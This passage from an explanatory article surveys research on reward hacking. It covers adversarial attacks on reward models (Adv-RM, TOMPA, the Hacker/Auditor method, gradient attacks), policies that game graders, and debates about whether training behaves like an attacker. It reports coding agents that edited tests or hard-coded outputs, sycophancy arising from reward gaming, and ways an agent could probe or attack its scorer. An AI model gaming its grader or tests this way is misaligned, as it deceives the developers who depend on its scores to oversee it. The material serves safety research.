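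People counted between 17.7% and 23.6% of the overtrained policy's pairs as successes against the large models. Even these rates may overstate how much the policy exploited the models, because the standard criterion counts every disagreement between the target and the judge as a success. A reward model that disagrees with people on a fifth of ordinary pairs would produce a success rate of about 20% without any attack. The comparison doesn't include ordinary pairs, so the background rate is unknown.

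The overtrained policy also had few chances to find rare exploits. If it used the same batch settings as the adversary, it generated at most about 61,000 responses in 240 steps. An exploit that the base policy writes once in a million responses would have had roughly a 6% chance of appearing at all. The experiment is decent evidence that moderate overtraining doesn't lead to the exploits that Adv-RM finds, but we can't infer from it what would happen in a run ten times as long.

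There is also reason to think that a longer run would not have settled on these exploits. In the same analysis that compared disagreement with quality, the target scored the adversary's responses about the same as the base policy's ordinary ones. That is enough for Adv-RM, whose threshold is only the base policy's average. A policy maximizing the target's score would gain little from switching to such responses, and as its good answers improved, switching would lower its score. The adversary found exploits that are expressible and can be reached by trial and error from an ordinary chat model, but ordinary training might not retain them.

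Adv-RM's high success rates measure how often a policy can find a response that scores above average on one network and very badly by another standard, when it is directly rewarded for doing so. They therefore don't estimate the chance that a normal run will go wrong.

### Retraining on what the adversary found

Bukharin and colleagues wanted these responses mainly as training data. They paired each one with an above-average response from the base policy, labelled the base policy's response as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data. No person checked the labels. They then trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it again, and added the responses that the new attack found. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

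The retrained reward models delayed overoptimization. In the test with real preference data, policies kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model, according to the language-model judges and the Llama-Nemotron reward model. In the synthetic test, the policy's peak gold reward rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that the reward fell less afterwards. The reward models in these tests had 8 billion parameters, so the researchers didn't show that the three large targets can be repaired in the same way.

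The whole procedure takes 672 GPU-hours, about three times the 224 needed for standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, probably because the adversary's responses are so similar to each other that the reward model overfits to them.

Removing the adversary's exploits may have helped with the ordinary policy's because the two policies were using the same ones. Or the reward model may have learned to give unusual text lower scores in general, which would act a bit like a KL penalty, since every added pair trains it to prefer something the base policy wrote over something it would rarely write. One baseline, RRM, also augments the training data, using ordinary responses to other prompts, and it did well, though its training was less stable. A control with other kinds of strange text in place of the adversary's responses would help to separate the two explanations.

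*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar benefit with reward models trained on a mixture of attacks. Policies trained against them drifted less per token from the starting model, and a language-model judge preferred their responses to those of policies trained against the ordinary reward model. Better accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't explain the improvement, because the most heavily hardened reward model did worse than the ordinary one on held-out preference data yet led to better policies. The smaller drift fits the idea of general caution.

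In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Adv-RM against their own method. They object that two reward models trained on similar data share biases. If both overrate flattery, they will agree about a flattering answer, and an adversary that looks for disagreement will never find that answer. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

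The alternative uses a policy called the Hacker and a small classifier called the Auditor:

1. The Hacker trains to raise the score of a fixed reward model, with a KL penalty that keeps its text plausible.
2. The researchers pick out suspicious responses. A response is suspicious if it scores well above the answer that people preferred and if, inside the reward model, it differs from the rejected answer in another direction than the preferred answer does.
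3. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and learns to separate suspicious responses from good ones.
4. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor catches it, so it looks for exploits that the Auditor misses, and the Auditor trains on those in turn.

Afterwards, an ordinary policy trains on the reward model's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks when the Auditor flags a possible exploit. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means hard-coding outputs or changing the tests instead of solving the problem.

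| Training | Sycophancy | Average length, summaries | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| Same, with KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 tokens | 43.7% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 tokens | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 tokens | 32.3% |
| Reward reduced by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |

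Adv-RM helped in all three settings. A group with a competing method ran this test, so the improvement over ordinary training is more convincing than the gap that remained. Still, we would expect that gap if Adv-RM mostly finds quirks of a single reward model, while ordinary training also exploits biases that many reward models share. Retraining on the Hacker's responses worked somewhat better, and the Hacker is closer to an ordinary policy because it maximizes the score itself and is trained with a KL penalty.

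A Hacker trained only on code gaming also became 22.5% more sycophantic, even though it received no reward for sycophancy. Learning exploits on one kind of prompt can apparently change how a policy behaves on others.

Where answers can be checked, training an adversary doesn't require a second reward model to identify bad outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains such an adversary against a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. A generator is trained to change a correct step into a wrong one that the reward model still accepts, and its reward depends on whether the changed step is actually wrong.

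### Scrambling the policy's words

TOMPA needs only the fixed substitution of tokens between the policy and the reward model, with no comparison model. Zhang and colleagues call one version random permutation, which shuffles the whole vocabulary once at random. With a vocabulary of three words, the shuffle might turn "the" into "ran", "dog" into "the" and "ran" into "dog". If the policy writes "the dog ran", the reward model then receives "ran the dog".

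The other version, identity mapping, uses two models with different vocabularies. A language model represents each token as a number, and the same number stands for different tokens in different vocabularies. Zhang and colleagues took the numbers that Qwen3-8B produced and decoded them with a Llama model's vocabulary, so the resulting text was also gibberish.

In both versions, the policy trained on 64 prompts per step from real user conversations, with eight responses to each. Responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and training used no KL penalty. The researchers then tested the policy on 100 other prompts, with eight responses to each, and counted how many of the 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

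| Target | Text that the reward model received | Mean score | Responses above GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | |
| Same | random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Same | random permutation, before training | −18.15 | 1.125% |
| Same | random permutation, after training | +43.78 | 100% |
| Same | identity mapping, after training | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | GPT-5's answers | +8.12 | |
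| Same | random tokens | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Same | random permutation, after training | +14.81 | 92.9% |
| Same | identity mapping, after training | +16.86 | 97.9% |

Before training, permuted text scored far below random tokens, so shuffling alone didn't produce a working exploit. Nine of the 800 untrained responses did beat GPT-5's answer, but GPT-5's scores vary between prompts, so its answer may have scored poorly in some of those cases. During training, the policy gained about 62 points on average by trial and error.

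With identity mapping against the Llama-based reward model, the mean score rose slowly for about 500 steps and then quickly. It passed GPT-5's mean score within 1,500 steps. At 512 responses per step, 1,500 steps produce about 768,000 scores, which is not unusual for a training run.

The exploit also depended on the whole response. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the identity-mapped responses, versions under 1,024 tokens got low or negative scores from both reward models. The Llama-based model gave about +7 to the first 1,792 tokens and over +30 to all 2,048. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a length-dependent failure, but truncating a response also removes its ending, so the test doesn't show whether the model rewarded length or something in the last 256 tokens. In either case, a policy that wrote only the first half of such a response would get little or no reward.

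### What the mapping changes

A permutation doesn't let the policy write anything new. Since each token becomes exactly one other token, every string that the reward model could receive from the unscrambled policy can still reach it through the permutation. What changes is how likely each string is. Repetitive gibberish, which an ordinary chatbot hardly ever writes, becomes an easy thing to produce. (A response that repeats one word arrives as a response that repeats another, and the winning strings are full of repetition.)

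The permutation also makes good answers practically impossible, because the reward model would receive a sensible English sentence only if the policy wrote exactly the right nonsense. In ordinary training, a policy can raise its score by writing better answers, which are close to what it already writes. TOMPA's policy couldn't do that, so it learned which bad text scored best.

An ordinary policy starts from fluent answers, so training would probably push it away from gibberish. Repeating the experiment with the same policy, reward model and settings, but without the mapping, would test whether it reaches gibberish anyway. Zhang and colleagues report no such run, and no other group seems to have tried one. Without that comparison, TOMPA shows only that training on the score alone finds nonsense exploits when the policy is already likely to write nonsense.

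The overtrained policies of Bukharin and colleagues are the nearest substitute. Strong reward models scored their text without any scrambling, and the policies ended up producing excessive formatting, not gibberish. But they were trained for at most 240 steps, and TOMPA's scores were still rising slowly at that point even with the mapping. One of the Adv-RM exploits, gibberish in the middle of a long answer, shows that an ordinary chat model can learn to write nonsense without scrambling, at least when the training reward also depends on a second reward model.

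A KL penalty would have discouraged TOMPA's exploit but might not have prevented it. With a penalty of 0.1 points per nat, a gain of 62 points would offset about 620 nats of KL divergence, or 0.3 nats per token over 2,048 tokens. Twenty unlikely tokens in a row can account for a large part of that total, but repeating them adds little, because a language model assigns high probability to a phrase it has already written several times.

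Neither experiment shows that ordinary training would both find an exploit and keep it. Adv-RM's policies reached their exploits through normal text, but those exploits may not score high enough for ordinary training to keep. Training would certainly keep TOMPA's exploits because they score so high, but the only policy known to have found them had a scrambled vocabulary.

### When good answers are out of reach

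Ordinary training can come close to TOMPA's conditions when the task is too hard for the policy to raise its score much by doing it well. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The only reward was a process reward model's score, between 0 and 1. The training didn't scramble the policies' text or deliberately reward wrong answers. The policies reached scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

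Such a small model could hardly solve these problems even before training, so the low accuracy isn't a decline. But the scores no longer indicated how well the policies solved the problems. Policies trained against the Skywork reward models learned to write elaborate, flawed reasoning, and those trained against a Qwen reward model wrote very little, which left few errors to find.

Tiwari and colleagues also used gradients to attack the same reward models, adding up to 100 optimized tokens to flawed solutions. The smallest Skywork model's average score rose from 0.237 to 0.954, and the same tokens worked on solutions to problems from another year. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the score rose only from 0.287 to 0.352. On the Qwen model, it fell from 0.658 to 0.437. This failed search is little evidence that the Qwen model lacks exploits, and the policy trained on that model's scores did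 find one, which was to write almost nothing.

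## Whether a training process behaves like an attacker

Researchers who agree that learned objectives make serious errors still disagree about whether to treat training as an attack on those objectives. The main arguments date from 2022 and 2023, when most policies were chatbots that did little besides write text. These arguments still matter because no experiment covers every policy and scorer, so anyone predicting what a longer run or a more capable policy would do has to decide which experiments it would resemble.

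### Incentive, ability and intent

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Adam Gleave's statement of FAR.AI's position, rates a policy's incentive to exploit a learned reward model as high and its ability to do so as medium. It also rates an imitation learner's ability as medium, but its incentive as low, because its objective is only to match a set of examples. Ability depends on how much computing the system can use to find an exploit and how much it knows about the model that scores it, which can range from a rough idea of how such models work to a copy of the weights.

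Despite the "medium" rating, the essay predicts that even an unsophisticated policy will have little trouble exploiting its overseer, partly because the algorithms for finding adversarial inputs are much simpler than the networks they fool. It acknowledges in a footnote that these algorithms need the network's gradient, but the gradient turned out to matter little for images. Square Attack, for example, fooled a classifier on every photograph tested, using random coloured squares and the classifier's output score. A more serious gap in the argument is that image attackers can submit any image they like, while a policy starts from ordinary text and has to reach the exploit from there.

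Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, published a very different view in the same month, March 2023, in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky rather than FAR.AI. Yudkowsky argues that making AI safe requires thinking the way computer security experts do. Pope objects that security deals with opponents who study a defence and look for a way round it, and training has none. He argues that a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. If a training method produces good values 99% of the time, he expects it to keep that success rate, because gradient descent doesn't change its tendencies to defeat the method. In a later comment, he wrote that the laws governing training are not "thinking back", though he accepts that a misaligned AI would think back if somebody created one.

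Pope's 99% is a share of attempts at training an AI, whereas a share of outputs can change during training. Suppose a reward model judges 99% of the base policy's responses correctly and badly overrates the other 1%. Policy gradient makes the overrated responses more common, and they can make up half of all outputs at a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats from the base policy. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's outputs has then fallen from 99% to 50%. A security measure fails in much the same way, but here nobody studied the defence or planned an attack.

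FAR.AI doesn't attribute intent to training either. It puts "try" in quotation marks when describing an optimization process that will "try" to exploit a helper even if the trained system doesn't. A commenter on Pope's argument also called training neutral, but pointed out that it searches through possible programs for one that scores well, so developers have to think about what the search will find.

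The disagreement is therefore about how powerful the search is. Square Attack succeeds without any intent, while a malicious person with 20 queries would get less than 1% of the shift that the gradient gives, by the linear estimate used earlier.

Intent helps an attacker skip steps. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, compared alignment to securing code that has a dozen flaws, none of them fatal alone. An intelligent attacker can work out how to chain them. Policy gradient can also build an exploit from parts, as in the nine-feature example, but only if the parts raise the score along the way. If only the complete chain raises the score, a person can still plan it, but a training run can find it only by chance. People can also change their methods. Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defences they studied by working out why each one's gradients were hidden, whereas a training run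 applies the same update rule whatever the scorer.

### Whether fresh labels are enough

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to FAR.AI's essay that ordinary training on human feedback doesn't need an adversarially robust reward model, provided that human labels keep arriving. Gleave restated the process roughly like this:

1. The policy trains against the reward model and starts to exploit an error.
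2. The exploit shows up in the responses that annotators compare, and they mark it down.
3. Developers retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, so the exploit stops paying.
4. Training continues, the policy finds another error, and the cycle repeats.

Gleave took the argument to be that enough cycles would produce a robust reward model. Greenblatt said that the reward model never has to be robust, only accurate on average for the responses that the current policy produces. Each batch of labels lets the policy move a bit further before the reward model needs correcting again. On this view, a less robust reward model needs more labels, which Greenblatt calls a problem of sample efficiency. In 2023 he thought that the extra labeling was acceptable and that less of it was needed as models grew. He also said that training without fresh labels was probably hopeless unless something like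 a strong KL penalty limited how far the policy moved.

Some experiments support him. Singh and colleagues' robot arm needed only 25 to 75 answers from a person per task. Bukharin and colleagues stopped their own attack by adding about 1,000 comparisons in each of two rounds, although an automatic rule supplied those labels. Go programs kept losing to new adversaries after repeated retraining. This is weaker evidence against label refresh than it first appears, because a Go program has to withstand any opponent, while a reward model has to cope with one policy whose outputs annotators can read.

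Annotators do have to see the exploit in time. If they check 500 random responses at each refresh, they have a 99% chance of seeing an exploit that appears in 1% of responses, but only a 39% chance if it appears in 0.1%. By the earlier equation for a single exploit, an exploit that spreads from 0.1% to half of all responses spends about nine-tenths of that time below 1%, and only about 1% of it rising from 10% to half. A developer who rarely refreshes the labels could therefore find nothing wrong in one batch and a badly exploited reward model in the next. Checking the highest-scoring responses first would help, as it did for Singh and colleagues.

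Gleave's main reply was that the number of labels could grow exponentially. Suppose a reward model overrates 20 quirks of style, which a response can combine freely. Developers need only 20 corrections if correcting a quirk once fixes it wherever it appears, but more than a million if each correction fixes only one exact combination. In the second case, Gleave said, they might as well drop the reward model and train directly on human judgements. The evidence is mixed on which case is closer to reality. The comparisons that Bukharin and colleagues added seem to have generalised well, whereas Go programs often learned to resist one version of the ring attack and then lost to an almost identical one.

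He also doubted that the accidental adversarial training in this cycle would work better than deliberate adversarial training, which still leaves models vulnerable. One answer, suggested by Greenblatt's position, is that deliberate training usually aims to protect a model from every input an attacker might choose, which is much harder than being accurate on one policy's outputs.

Gleave expected the cost to rise once developers want better-than-human performance. Feedback training on chatbots mostly brings out abilities that the base model already has. Teaching a new ability would take many more training steps. Collecting enough fresh labels to keep up might be too expensive, so developers would rely on a reward model for longer than they should.

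Greenblatt also pointed to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected that this method would hide the problem instead of removing it, because the method's formula comes from the same KL-penalised objective.

They also disagreed about the harm. Greenblatt expected policies that exploit a reward model to be a bit less useful but not dangerous. He also expected the problem to appear early, because it doesn't take a clever model, and companies would then have commercial reasons to fix it. Gleave worried that even a short period of rewarding bad behaviour could give the policy a tendency to work against its developers. He thought later corrections might remove this tendency, or might teach the policy to hide it. In an experiment by Beigi and colleagues, a policy rewarded for gaming code also became more sycophantic.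 This is some evidence that exploits can change other behaviour, but it doesn't show that a policy learns to hide from correction.

To avoid this, Gleave proposed rolling the policy back. Developers would train it for a while, label its outputs, improve the reward model, then return the policy to its earlier checkpoint and repeat the training. The version they keep would never have been rewarded for the exploits that the discarded version found, as long as the new labels corrected them. This would take more labels and compute than the ordinary cycle, and Gleave suggested using the increase to measure how serious the lack of robustness is.

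After they discussed it in person, Gleave wrote that he had moved towards Greenblatt's view for the standard case. He thought that, at worst, the policy would move from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. He still thought the number of labels needed could be very large and might vary a lot between tasks. He no longer saw the effect of early exploits on the policy as his central concern.

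The remaining case was work too complicated for people to judge. Annotators can't mark down an exploit they don't recognise, so more labels won't help. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object is a simple example. Gleave saw one possible solution, which is to train a reward model to output "I don't know" on unusual inputs and pass those inputs to a stronger form of oversight. But reliably detecting adversarial inputs is itself unsolved.

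### Agents that search for high grades

A trained system could also search for plans that would be graded highly. Alex Turner argues against building such systems in a series of essays that includes *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022). He imagines a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard or about how she would rate his behaviour. Either way, he studies at first. But if he cares about her ratings, then as he gets cleverer he starts to look for anything that would make her rate him highly, including ways to manipulate her.

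This is an extreme case of the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-rated option to be overrated. Suppose that all plans are equally good and that the errors in their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated of three plans is then overrated by 0.85 on average, and the best-rated of a million by 4.9. This is a small problem for someone choosing between three research projects, one of Turner's examples. But an agent that searches every possible plan will also reach plans so strange that the errors in their ratings no longer follow a bell curve. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an actor of similar intelligence.

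The boy who cares about working hard uses that value to decide what to do and what to think about. He has no reason to look for thoughts that would fool him about it, because being fooled would lead him to work less. He can still make mistakes. One commenter imagined him asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more diligent. Turner agreed that this could happen but said the boy would have come across the error without looking for it.

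Turner's argument is about what a trained agent pursues, and he explicitly excludes using a grader to supply rewards during training. It therefore doesn't show that a reward model full of errors would be harmless in training. Under policy gradient, rewards shape the policy, but the policy need not aim at getting them. Best-of-*n* sampling, by contrast, does select the output with the highest grade, but it chooses among only *n* ordinary outputs and no part of it has a goal.

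One commenter objected that developers need accurate grading in either case, because rewarding the wrong behaviour in training will give the agent the wrong values. A defender of Turner's view answered that an agent with values needs only the right values, while an agent that seeks high grades also needs a grader that can withstand its search. The defender hoped that developers could check why a model makes its decisions without grading every plan. They agreed that it wasn't obvious which design was better, though the defender still thought values were more promising.

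A commenter on Turner's third essay argued that the problem comes back as an agent matures. Suppose the boy moves to a tropical island and has to study alone. His old habits no longer fit, so he makes "work hard" an explicit goal and plans around it. A capable agent might do this with all its values, combining them into a single target, and any mistake in that target would then be open to exploitation. Another commenter replied that the agent would still use its existing values to decide whether to adopt such a target, and that people rarely give up their ordinary values for one principle.

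None of the experiments on reward models tests Turner's distinction. Li and colleagues trained small policies that learned to submit empty answers, which requires no goal. But the distinction does affect whether training finds an exploit. An agent that recognises an exploit and avoids it won't sample it, so policy gradient can't reinforce it, while an agent looking for high grades will try exploits on purpose.

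### When the policy can reason or run code

The earlier estimates of how often a run samples a rare exploit assume that the policy writes it by chance. A policy that reasons before it answers can also work the exploit out. Suppose an exploit would turn up by chance once in a billion responses, but the policy reasons about how the grader works in one response in 1,000, and works out the exploit in a tenth of those. The exploit then appears once in 10,000 responses, so a run of 512,000 samples would contain about 51 examples on average instead of 0.0005. If they score well, policy gradient also reinforces the reasoning that led to them, which may lead the policy to other exploits.

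Reasoning helps a policy most in exploiting broad biases. A policy could guess from what it has read about graders that they like long, confident answers. Reasoning alone would not reveal the particular gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found, because finding it takes experiments or access to the scorer's weights.

A policy that can run code could do those experiments if it had a copy of the scorer. At 100 queries a second, a program would take about two minutes to make the 11,550 queries that Ilyas and colleagues typically needed for one photograph, so the policy could do this within a single response. Without a copy of the scorer, the program could attack a public model and try the exploit on the real one. This sometimes works. Li and colleagues found that strings that fooled a small judge also fooled a much larger reward model, but most of the exploits that Bukharin and colleagues found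 transferred poorly.

In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported coding agents that edited the tests for their own work, or wrote programs that passed the tests without solving the problem. A policy can learn such behaviour as a habit, without reasoning about a grader. A habit could also explain the rise in code gaming that Beigi and colleagues saw under an ordinary reward model.

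Tests are usually fixed programs, so an agent that edits them hasn't found an adversarial input of a learned objective. Hundreds of agents that shared their results could still make such inputs easier to find, because together they could get enough scores to tune an exploit even if a single agent might not.

An agent that studies its scorer is "thinking back" in Pope's sense, and Pope accepts that security methods are appropriate against a misaligned AI. FAR.AI's essay recommends isolating the scorer from the system as far as possible, but notes that this only partly works when the scorer supplies the training signal. Developers can keep the reward model's weights secret and stop the policy from querying it while generating a response, but training will still carry information about the scores into the policy's weights.
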